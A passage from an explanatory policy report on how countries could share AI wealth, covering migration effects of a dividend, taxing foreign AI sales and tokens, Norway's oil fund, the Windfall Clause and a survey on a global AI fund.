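The last row is the least reliable. The 1.3 refers to net migration, so using it for arrivals overstates the effect, and visa limits would stop many of the 624,000 from coming. The estimates also assume people expect to live on $25,000, and the percentages double for those who expect to live on half that. But even in the high case, a $12,000 payment would fall by less than 2% after ten years.

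With a $1,030 dividend, about 99% of newcomers would have come anyway under Adema's estimate, and 95% in the high case. A five-year wait would reduce the dividend's value to a permanent migrant by a fifth, so it might deter a fifth of the 11,500 extra arrivals, or about 2,500 people a year. But it would also withhold $5,150 from each of the million people who arrive each year. With about 5 million people waiting at any time, everyone else would get roughly $15 more a year. The magnet effect is therefore a poor argument for a long wait at this level of payment. The effect becomes more serious at $12,000 a year, when a large minority of arrivals in the high case would be coming for the money, but a country worried about numbers could also change its visa limits directly.

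A government could check these estimates only if it started counting before it announced the dividend. Koreans began moving within days of an announcement, months before the first payment, so a baseline taken when payments start would already include many of the people the policy attracted. The useful records are monthly arrivals and departures by visa type and country of origin, starting at least a year before the bill. A jump in asylum claims or family visas that didn't also occur in neighbouring countries would suggest a magnet effect. If registered addresses jumped without a similar rise in school enrolment or electricity use, that would suggest people were moving only on paper.

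## What a country without AI companies can do for itself

Most countries buy AI from abroad. They gain when their people and businesses use it, but most of the profit goes to foreign shareholders, and most of the tax on that profit goes to foreign governments. Suppose a translation agency in Uzbekistan replaces a translator paid $10,000 a year with a foreign AI service that costs $2,400 a year. If the translator finds another job at the same pay, Uzbekistan is $7,600 a year better off. If the translator finds no other work, the country is $2,400 a year worse off, because it gets the same translations but now pays a foreign company for them.

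How much Uzbekistan keeps also depends on the price of the service. If only one company could supply it, that company might charge $9,000, and Uzbekistan would keep $1,000 of the gain even if the translator found work. Countries that buy AI therefore depend on competition between AI companies as well as on their own labour markets.

A country can benefit from using AI without developing any. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, while the United States came 24th. But people in richer countries generally use AI more, so the countries that most need the gains have so far received fewer of them.

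### How much countries might gain from using AI

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimates how much AI will add to income per head over ten years. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to yearly growth, depending on the country. After ten years, income per head would be about 1% higher than without AI in the country that gains least and about 10% higher in the country that gains most.

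The estimate starts by multiplying three numbers for each industry in each country: the productivity gain on a task when someone uses AI, the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with, and the expected rise in the share of firms using it. The researchers set the productivity gain at 30%, based on experiments with workers. If AI could help with 40% of an industry's tasks and adoption rose by 25 percentage points, productivity would rise by 3% over the decade (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25).

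They then put these gains into a model of world trade covering 76 economies. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, which helps its customers at home and abroad but hurts competitors that haven't improved. The results vary with how fast AI spreads. The slow scenario assumes it spreads as electricity did, the central one as computers and the internet did, and the fast one as mobile phones did.

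| Countries | Points added to yearly growth, slow to fast | Extra income after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 | 0.3% to 2% |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| India, China | 0.4 to 1 | 4% to 10% |
| Luxembourg, Switzerland, United States | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4% to 13% |

Mexico and Colombia gain little from AI partly because they have fewer of the industries it affects most, such as finance and software, but low adoption matters more. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity, instead of 0.1.

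A country that doesn't adopt AI may gain little from cheaper imports alone. Filippucci and colleagues modeled one country at a time using no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, because its exporters lost sales to more productive rivals. The loss was large for countries that sell financial or software services, such as Britain and Israel, and for commodity exporters such as Norway and Saudi Arabia, whose customers can easily switch suppliers.

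Countries may also learn to use AI from their trading partners. Strong learning of this kind would triple Mexico's gain and raise Colombia's, Chile's and Costa Rica's by 40% to 90%. These estimates are optimistic because they require learning about six times as strong as the researchers inferred from evidence on patents.

Two assumptions make the results too favourable to countries that buy AI. The model leaves out AI companies' profits and assumes that competition passes the gains on to users, so it can't show how much money a country loses to foreign shareholders. It also holds employment constant, so the translator in Tashkent always finds another job. The assumed 30% gain has the opposite effect, because it comes from experiments with early AI assistants and later systems can do far more work on their own.

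The figures for particular countries are uncertain too. The trade data are from 2019, and the adoption rates for Latin America are statistical estimates rather than survey results. The study also reports results only for OECD and G20 members, which leaves out nearly all of the poorest countries. The finding that a country gains much more by using AI than by waiting for cheaper imports seems more reliable than any single number.

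These gains arrive as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, and some people will get none of them. A government that wants to pay everyone a dividend still needs revenue, and it can raise some from AI sales, foreign shares or the things that AI companies have to buy.

### Taxing what AI companies sell

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office. An AI company can sell to Kenya without one. Digital services taxes avoid the problem by taxing revenue from local users instead of profit. France charges 3%. Britain's 2% tax, in place since 2020, raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 tax year, or £12 a person. Kenya treats 10% of a foreign company's digital sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales.

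A tax on revenue applies even to AI companies that make losses, but it can take a large share of the profit from a company with thin margins. A 3% tax takes 30% of the profit from a company that earns 10% on its sales. Many existing taxes of this kind wouldn't cover much AI, because legislators wrote them for online advertising, social media and marketplaces. A government that wants to tax chatbot subscriptions would have to include them explicitly in the law.

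Customers may end up paying a tax on foreign AI companies. When Britain introduced its digital services tax, Google added 2% to the bills for advertisements shown there. If AI companies did the same in Kenya, the tax would mostly move money from Kenyans who use AI to other Kenyans. That could still be fair, but it wouldn't give Kenya a share of foreign profits.

#### The stalled OECD deal

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed to a plan, negotiated through the OECD, that would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals selling to their residents. It covered companies with more than €20 billion in global sales and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where a company's customers live could have taxed a quarter of its profit above that margin, divided among them according to sales. In return, governments would have dropped their digital services taxes.

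Suppose the example company, with its $10 billion of profit and $100 million of sales in Kenya, has worldwide sales of $40 billion. Its excess profit is $6 billion, so market countries could tax $1.5 billion. Kenya's share, in proportion to its sales, would be $3.75 million, and a 30% tax on that would raise about $1.1 million. The 3% tax on sales would raise $3 million. On these numbers, Kenya's decision not to join the agreement in 2021 was reasonable.

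The plan needs a treaty that can't take effect without the United States, because the countries that ratify it must be home to about 60% of the companies it covers. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States, and the treaty remains stalled. Another part of the agreement, a 15% minimum tax on multinationals, has taken effect in many countries, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American groups from its main rules. That tax does little for market countries, since the extra revenue goes mainly to headquarters countries and low-tax countries where companies record their profits.

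Developing countries have put more hope in a United Nations tax convention, which governments aim to finish in 2027. It is to include a protocol on taxing services sold across borders. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025, so even a good agreement might not bind the country where most of the large AI companies are based.

#### American retaliation

In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that more than a dozen countries already had such taxes. Canada gave in to similar pressure in June 2025, cancelling its tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

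Trump might find it hard to impose such a tariff immediately. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had based on an emergency powers law, and the 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. A 100% tariff would probably have to rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which requires an investigation first. But the administration does use that law, as it did in November against 14 economies in a dispute about manufacturing (USTR, 2026). The need to investigate first might give a country that taxes AI sales some months to negotiate or back down.

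A government can weigh the threat by comparing the tax revenue with the country's exports to the United States. Kenya sells Americans roughly $700 million of goods a year, much of it clothing. Losing 1% of those sales would cost its exporters $7 million, more than twice what the tax would raise in the example. Uzbekistan sells little to the United States, so it has less to lose. Large groups of countries can resist better than small ones, so Kenya would be safer adopting the tax with the rest of the African Union than alone.

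Most countries could raise more with less risk through value added tax (VAT), which many already require foreign companies to charge on digital services. Businesses can usually reclaim VAT, so the revenue comes mainly from consumers. If consumers accounted for half of Uzbekistan's AI spending, its 12% VAT would raise twice as much as a 3% tax on all of that spending. Domestic sellers pay VAT too, which makes it harder to call the tax an attack on American companies. But VAT falls on the country's own consumers.

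### Taxing tokens

AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies often charge business customers by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on that bill. At a 10% rate, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer used. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the company keeps its servers. Only final use would be taxed, so a business that bought AI to build its own product wouldn't pay, and small AI companies would be exempt.

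The main difficulty is checking the number of tokens. A company could underreport its tokens to the tax authority, and outsiders can't see the hidden tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model.
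3. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model itself.

Only the last of these would work today, because researchers haven't solved the technical problems with the other two. It is also the hardest for a market country to use. Kenya has little power to inspect an American company's model, and the cloud company would usually be American too.

Some AI use would escape the tax entirely. A business that runs an open model on its own machines has no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips to find such users, but that would be a huge undertaking for a small tax. Free chatbots, which many people in poorer countries probably use, produce no bill either. Monthly subscriptions have a price but no charge per token.

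The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a fixed charge per token would cost Uzbek speakers more than English speakers if Uzbek takes more tokens. A charge set as a percentage of the bill has the same effect when the bill depends on tokens. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different languages.

They also recognise that the United States or China could block the tax by threatening small countries, and recommend that groups of willing countries adopt it together. A market country acting now would find it simpler to tax the price of AI services through a special VAT rate, which would reach nearly the same sales without anyone having to count tokens. Counting tokens would be worthwhile only if AI companies disguised their prices, for example by bundling AI with other products.

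### Owning foreign AI shares

Norway has no large AI company, but its government owns part of nearly all of them that trade on stock markets. The country's sovereign wealth fund, which saves money from oil and gas, was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.45 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It invests only outside Norway. At the end of June it owned these stakes, as listed by Fouche (2026), in *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit in first half*:

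| Company | Share owned | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion |
| Apple | 1.24% | $52 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1.17% | $50 billion |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion |
| Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing | 1.7% | $34 billion |

These total $233 billion, or about $42,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund can't buy shares in private AI companies directly, but Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

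Norway has profited greatly from the AI boom through its sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) reports a profit of 1,753 billion kroner for the first half of the year. Nine companies that make chips or chip-making machines, led by Samsung and SK Hynix, brought in about 45% of that, based on the list of top contributors in a Norges Bank Investment Management presentation (2026). Such concentration is risky. The ten largest holdings now make up a fifth of the fund, and its managers have warned that war or depression could wipe out much of its value.

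#### Norway's spending rule

On average over the business cycle, Norway's government may spend no more from its oil fund than the fund's expected return after inflation (Oil & Gas 360, *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund*, 2025). Fortune (2026) puts the limit at 3% of the fund a year. The government expected to spend 2.7% in 2026 (Norwegian government, *The Revised National Budget*). For 2027 it has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026), or about 2.8% of the fund's September value.

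The averaging matters because the fund's value moves a lot. It fell by 670 billion kroner between July and September 2026, partly because the krone rose. If the government had to spend exactly 3% of the latest value, that fall would have cut its spending by 20 billion kroner a year, about $400 a person.

Norway pays no individual dividend. The money it withdraws from its sovereign wealth fund goes into the state budget and covers about a quarter of spending, so people receive it as schools, hospitals and pensions, or as lower taxes. Dividing the 2027 withdrawal equally would give each resident about $12,000, but the government would have to cut about a quarter of its spending or raise taxes to replace the money. Norway set the fund up to support long-term government saving, and its manager describes the mission as building wealth for future generations.

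Inflation is another reason for restraint. According to *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26*, Norway's government limits its spending to avoid pushing up prices and interest rates. This is a good argument for a cap, but it doesn't favour services over cheques, since both put money into the economy. A country with poor public services and a government that people distrust might do better with cheques.

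Spending through the budget also means Norway does not need a rule for who qualifies for a dividend. The benefit goes to people who can use public services, mostly residents, so a Norwegian who moves to Spain loses most of it.

Technology companies made up about 23% of Norway's fund in June. If the same share of the 2027 spending came from them, that portion would be worth about $2,800 to each resident, more than twice the $1,030 that the example fund would pay each American. Not all technology shares are AI shares, but Norwegians can gain from the AI boom without having their own AI company.

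#### A country without savings

Norway had oil money to invest. Since 1996, its government has paid about 5,600 billion kroner into the fund, after withdrawals. That is a quarter of the fund's value, and the rest comes from investment returns and currency gains. The fund made a profit of about $184 billion in the first half of 2026, which Fouche compares to the annual GDP of Uzbekistan, a country of 39 million people.

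A fund worth 10% of Uzbekistan's GDP would hold $18.4 billion. If the government saved 1% of GDP a year and earned 4.5% after inflation, as Norway's fund has since 1998, it would get there in about eight and a half years. If the economy grew by 5% a year, the target would grow too, and reaching it would take just over ten years. Saving 1% of GDP means giving up about $47 a person each year that could have gone to clinics or roads, so the case for saving is weaker in a poor country than in Norway.

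Borrowing would be faster but riskier. If Uzbekistan borrowed the $18.4 billion at 8%, it would owe about $1.5 billion a year in interest. Norway's fund has returned 6.9% a year since 1998, before inflation. At that rate Uzbekistan would earn less than $1.3 billion a year and lose about $210 million. At the fund's 9.4% return over the last ten years, it would have made a profit. But a government that borrowed just before a crash would still owe the full debt while its shares were worth much less.

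Some countries could move reserves into shares. Uzbekistan's central bank holds more than $50 billion in reserves, mostly gold, and could sell some of the gold to buy shares. This is risky because a central bank needs its reserves to pay for imports in a crisis, when shares often fall too. Kenya, with much smaller reserves, would be unwise to try.

A cheaper method is to let pension funds invest more abroad. Workers would own the shares through their retirement savings, and the government would spend nothing. But this would leave out farmers, street traders and others without pensions, who are a large part of the workforce in most poor countries. To pay everyone, a poor government would have to save slowly from its mineral income or get help from other countries.

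### Earning from what AI needs

Countries can also sell AI companies what they need. South Korea has gained the most from this, through its tax surplus from memory chips, but few lower-income countries could build a chip industry in the next decade. They are more likely to sell minerals, electricity or land for data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a country may have influence because it dominates one essential input, even if AI does little for the rest of its economy. China's control of critical minerals gives it this kind of influence over the United States, but most mineral exporters have several competitors.

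Minerals also make up a small part of the cost of AI. A 100-megawatt data centre might contain 2,700 tonnes of copper, worth $27 million at $10,000 a tonne. A 5% royalty on that would bring the mining country a one-time $1.35 million, while the chips inside would cost billions. Mining countries gain more if AI raises the price of all the copper they sell. A country that mined 150,000 tonnes a year would earn an extra $150 million a year if the price rose by 10%. The government's share would depend on its royalties and on who owns the mines.

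Data centres bring steadier income because they use power all the time. At full load, a 100-megawatt centre uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a charge of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $17.5 million. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030. But the United States and China are expected to account for 80% of the growth, leaving the other fifth for all other countries to compete for.

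That competition can wipe out the income. If a government attracted the data centre by selling it power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour below cost, it would lose $17.5 million a year instead of gaining it. A 100-megawatt centre would also use about 1% of the electricity generated in Uzbekistan, which had severe power cuts in the winter of 2023. The signs of a bad deal are a long tax holiday, a secret electricity price or households losing power while the data centre keeps running. Permanent jobs are a weak reason to accept such a deal, since a finished data centre employs few people.

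### What Uzbekistan could pay

Suppose Uzbekistan considered a 3% tax on AI spending and a fund worth 10% of GDP that pays out 4% a year. Its GDP is about $184 billion, or roughly $4,700 a person. There is no good figure for its AI spending, so the table uses three assumptions. The lowest, 0.1% of GDP, is close to the share of Kenya's GDP that the $100 million of sales in the Kenyan example would represent. The table also shows the fund with a 3% payout, as in Norway, and the data centre charge.

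| Source of money | Total a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax, AI spending at 0.1% of GDP | $5.5 million | $0.14 |
| 3% tax, AI spending at 1% of GDP | $55 million | $1.40 |
| 3% tax, AI spending at 5% of GDP | $276 million | $7 |
| Charge on one 100-megawatt data centre | $17.5 million | $0.45 |
| Fund paying 4% | $736 million | $19 |
| Fund paying 3% | $552 million | $14 |

AI spending would have to reach about 13% of GDP before the tax raised as much as the fund. But the tax would cost the government almost nothing to start, while the fund would require $18.4 billion that Uzbekistan would first have to save, borrow or take from its reserves. If the fund copied Norway's mix of investments, less than a quarter of its income would come from technology companies. Investing only in AI companies would tie the fund's income more closely to AI wealth, but it would also be much riskier.

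Using AI well would probably be worth more than any of these payments. If Uzbekistan gained as much as the OECD model predicts for Indonesia and South Africa, its income per person would be $24 to $119 higher after ten years. A 3% tax shouldn't endanger much of that, though a 30% tax would be more worrying. If the 3% tax cut both AI use and the gain from it by 3%, the loss in the middle of the range would be about $2 a person, slightly more than the tax would raise if AI spending were 1% of GDP. The real loss would be a good deal smaller, because people would give up the least valuable uses first.

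Payments this small may not be worth sending as cash. Even a 50-cent transfer fee would take more than a third of a $1.40 dividend. Checking where people live would cost more still, so a strict residence test makes little sense. The government could save the money for several years and pay it out in one sum, or spend it on internet connections and training that help people use AI. It could also give the fund's whole $736 million to the poorest tenth of the population, who would get $189 each, but officials would then have to identify them.

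## Sharing AI wealth between countries

A country like Uzbekistan would need a share of the wealth controlled by AI companies and their headquarters countries to pay its people much more than $20 a year each. People disagree about whether it has a right to that share, and both sides could cite Sanders's bill, which is before the U.S. Senate. The bill's findings credit humanity's collective knowledge and accuse a few oligarchs of essentially stealing the work of hundreds of millions of people, but the cash would go to "the American people".

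### The case for a national claim

The simplest argument for paying only Americans is that AI companies depend on American courts, which American voters pay for, to enforce their contracts and protect their trade secrets. This is a good reason why Congress may tax the companies. It is a weaker reason for keeping all the proceeds in the United States, because a company that sells worldwide also depends on courts and copyright laws in countries such as Kenya and South Korea.

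Americans also paid for some of the research through federal grants. But Canada funded Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of deep learning when few others would, Taiwan's government helped found the company that makes most advanced AI chips, and many engineers at American labs went to school in China, India or Europe. If public investment creates a claim to AI wealth, several governments have one. The companies and their staff already pay US taxes, so anyone who argues from public investment has to show that those taxes are too small a return.

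A better argument is that people at home bear some of the costs of AI. Americans who live near data centres may pay more for electricity, and American pension savers will lose money if AI shares crash. But these costs justify only a payment of about the same size. If data centres added $100 a year to a family's power bill, that would justify paying the family $100, not the $4,100 that a household of four would get from the example fund. Some costs also fall abroad, since AI takes work from translators in Tashkent as well as in Ohio.

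Many people believe that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, much as parents owe more to their own children. This can justify favouring Americans regardless of who built AI, but only when sharing out wealth that belongs to the United States. How much of the wealth from AI belongs to the United States is a separate question.

### The case for a wider claim

*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, argues that sharing profits would acknowledge the labour and creativity behind AI, including training data that people produced over centuries. But people plainly didn't contribute equally. Roughly half of all web pages are in English. A farmer in Mali who speaks Bambara has probably added almost nothing to a training set, so a fund that paid people for their data would give far more to a prolific Reddit commenter in Ohio.

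The argument works better if we treat the knowledge as an inheritance. The people who developed writing, algebra and statistics are dead, and nobody alive has a stronger claim than anyone else to what they left. On this view, the farmer and the commenter should get the same amount. But steel, medicines and smartphones also rest on inherited knowledge, and hardly anyone thinks that everyone in the world owns an equal share of the profits from them. A supporter has to either accept a global claim on the profits of all technology or explain why AI is different.

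One difference is that AI companies copied the works themselves, often without permission. On this basis, Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* suggests that the public could grant the labs broad exemptions from copyright law in exchange for an income. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth worldwide.

Other arguments support narrower payments. Workers in Kenya labelled training data for less than $2 an hour, which is a good reason to pay those workers more, but not to pay other people in Kenya. Users abroad supply revenue and feedback, but customers don't normally own part of the companies they buy from, and their governments can tax the sales.

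Yelizarova's argument relies more on exposure to harm. The countries most vulnerable to disruption by AI often have the smallest tax base for helping people who lose their jobs. If machines become cheaper than the lowest-paid workers, companies may bring factories back to rich countries, and poor countries would lose the export jobs that many have relied on for growth. If that happens, the argument is strong, but it favours paying the people who lose most rather than everyone equally.

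The national arguments give Americans a good claim to control the fund and to receive more per person than foreigners. They don't give a convincing reason to pay foreigners nothing, particularly if Congress justifies the fund on the ground that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. A legislator who wants to pay only Americans would do better to drop that justification and rely on local costs and the government's duties to its citizens.

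### The Windfall Clause

People abroad have no vote in Congress, so some proposals seek commitments directly from AI companies. The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises, long before it is very rich, to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) outlined the idea, and a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it.

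The amount owed depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration, and the dollar figures assume a world economy of $120 trillion:

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of that slice given away |
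|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The example company, with $10 billion of profit, would owe nothing. A company with $200 billion of profit would owe 1% of the last $80 billion, which is $800 million, or about 10 cents for each person on Earth. In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold, though the most profitable technology companies have probably crossed it since. A single company would need about $2.9 trillion in annual profit to owe $350 billion, the example fund's yearly payout.

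The rates apply to each company separately, which is a serious weakness if several companies share the market. One company with $6 trillion of profit would owe about $970 billion, but five companies with $1.2 trillion each would owe a total of $54 billion.

#### Why a company could legally sign

The thresholds are high partly so that signing costs little. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests. Courts let directors give to charity within reason, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day they make it. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting those payments at 10% a year and multiplying by 1%, they estimate that the promise costs about $650 million, some 60% more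 than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the promise to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them and can be worth billions later.

The company would sign the contract with a distributor, meaning a charity or trust that receives the money and can sue for it. O'Keefe and colleagues think shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge the deal.

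The argument about cost was stronger in 2020 than it is now. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $170 billion today, and directors could hardly defend that as ordinary charity. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as very large profits came closer. No leading AI company appears to have signed. OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

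### How a company could avoid paying

A company might record its profits in a subsidiary that hasn't signed. There is good evidence that companies do this with windfalls from oil, gas and mining. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (2026), which uses large multinationals' worldwide records, estimates that 20 cents of each extra dollar of windfall profit goes to tax havens. In ordinary times the figure is about 12 cents, according to the Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026). AI companies could probably shift more, because a patent or a trained model is easier to move than a mine.

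The Windfall Clause can deal with profit shifting by counting the whole group's profit, wherever the group records it. Suppose a group makes $3 trillion and records a fifth of it in a tax haven. The group would owe about $370 billion if the contract covered all its profit, but only about $250 billion if it left out the profit in the tax haven. A presentation for the Addis Tax Initiative recommends the same approach for windfall taxes, with governments then dividing the total among countries by sales or production.

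Counting the whole group's profits doesn't help if the group makes none. A company that spent all its spare revenue on research would owe nothing, however dominant it became. Yelizarova thinks the original clause is probably inadequate because companies can keep delaying the threshold by hiding or reinvesting profits.

A company could also sell its technology before earning large profits from it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the technology was worth. But the low rate on the second slice makes an early sale attractive. A company that made $500 billion by selling a promising model would owe $3.8 billion, and a buyer that had not signed would owe nothing even if it later earned trillions from the model.

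Suing the seller might not help much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a court would not undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. The court might also award little in damages, because a judge could regard future windfall profits as "remote speculation", so breaking the contract could be cheaper than keeping it. The analysis recommends two measures, though it regards neither as foolproof: naming a panel of experts in advance to set the damages, and promising shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

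Shares seem the better basis for other reasons too. A distributor that owned shares would gain when the company reinvested its profits, and would have a claim on the proceeds if the company sold its technology. But the company would have to give up something valuable immediately, which the clause lets it avoid.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are easier to enforce than the Windfall Clause, and that an elected government has more right to decide how to spend the money. They prefer the clause mainly because a national tax would overwhelmingly benefit the country that collected it, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

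### A global dividend

The 2020 report outlined three ways to spend the money. Experts could give grants to the most cost-effective projects, a fund could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, or a trust could hold the money for every living person equally. Yelizarova's global dividend is closest to the trust. It would pay individuals regularly from a fund that belonged to all of humanity, starting with the poorest communities and expanding to others as the fund grew.

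#### Who would hold the money

The legal form is still undecided. In the recorded talk *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova listed several options to study, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf (a permanent Islamic endowment). O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up trusts in several countries, so that if one government seized the trust in its country, the money could go to the others.

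If nobody can seize a fund, the people it serves will also find it hard to control. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska, whose legislature can cut the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, where tribal law protects the payments. The tribe pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue and holds children's shares in trust until adulthood. But the tribe's members can turn to their own government and community if something goes wrong, whereas a farmer in Niger would have to challenge a trust in Guernsey.

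Letting the company choose who gets the money would be worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a chief executive in charge of the donations would go from owning a few percent of the profits to controlling perhaps half of them, and could direct money to political causes. By contrast, the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* proposes a new international institution to fund education, health and climate infrastructure. Its fund isn't specific to AI, and it wouldn't need a list of individual recipients because it would pay for services and infrastructure.

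#### Who would pay in

Nobody is currently committed to paying. Besides company pledges, Yelizarova suggests that the fund could acquire shares in AI companies, that AI labs could require businesses that replace much of their workforce to contribute, or that governments could contribute part of their AI tax revenue. Charging businesses looks like the weakest option, because labs that didn't require the contribution would win customers from those that did.

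If OpenAI gave the 5% stake it has discussed with Washington to a global fund instead, and the fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, the annual payout would be about $2.1 billion, or 26 cents for each person on Earth.

Governments have a poor record of sharing benefits between countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research and usually received little of the benefit, despite international agreements. They also expect the United States and China to use AI benefits to win allies, as both countries do with foreign aid. A government that depended on such payments might lose them if it voted against the donor at the United Nations. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, a very large market for American AI companies, might have enough bargaining power to demand better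 terms.

#### How the fund would identify people

Yelizarova doesn't specify how the fund would identify people. If it paid everyone on Earth, it would need to verify only that each person was real, alive and not already paid. It wouldn't need a residence test, and nobody would gain by moving. But roughly 800 million people, most of them in poor countries, have no official proof of identity, so a fund that relied on national documents would miss many of the people it was supposed to help first.

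Identifying people by their bodies instead of documents also has problems. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to prove that each is a unique human. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected Kenyans' data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data.

Starting with the poorest communities would be more practical, because staff could visit each household in a chosen village, record who lives there and send the money by phone, much as the charity GiveDirectly already does. But equally poor people in the next village would get nothing, and some of them would move there. South Koreans began moving to the basic income counties before any money arrived, so the fund should record residents before it announces the chosen villages. Warning signs would be a village list that grows quickly after the announcement, or many names that share one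 phone number.

### What people want from a global fund

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with the Windfall Trust to ask 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share AI wealth. The project's report, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, found that 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, while 9% chose government grants or better public services. The fund should serve the poorest regions first, according to 64%, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. If money was short, 55% would give larger amounts to a smaller group in real need.

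The preference for cash is less firm than it looks. When the survey asked what people would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. The organisers suspect that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. This fits with other results from the survey, in which 56% distrusted their government and 49% worried about corruption in the fund. The wording may also matter, because people can more easily imagine a global fund sending money than running a local hospital.

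Asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46% of respondents chose the inheritance argument, that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% said that companies had trained AI on people's data without consent. Europeans narrowly put lost jobs first, and half of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa chose that reason.

Opinions about who should control the fund depended on its size. For a new fund, 52% wanted a small team of experts, while 69% wanted a large representative council for one that operated worldwide. More people wanted the council's members chosen for expertise (48%) than elected (34%) or appointed by governments (11%).

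The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific says it sets quotas so that each region's share matches its share of the world's population, but where participants are scarce it accepts people from any country in the region, first come, first served. Of the respondents, 67% were under 35. All of them needed reliable internet access, so few people in extreme poverty can have taken part. Respondents' support for paying the poorest first is therefore probably not self-interest, but the survey can't show what the poorest people want for themselves.

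The exercise also reveals little about the voters whose consent matters most. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a sample in proportion to population would include only about 43 Americans. The organisers call it a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll. A much better test would be a national survey in which Americans are told how much of their own dividend would go abroad.

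### The example fund shared worldwide

If the example fund divided its $350 billion among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43 a year. An American would get about $990 less than from a national dividend. Alaska spends about $14 per recipient on administration, and at that rate administration would use up a third of the $43.

If the whole sum went instead to the roughly 810 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $430. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, measured at American prices. In a country where prices are 40% of American ones, $430 buys as much as $1,075 in the United States. The payment would bring someone there with no other income almost up to the line.

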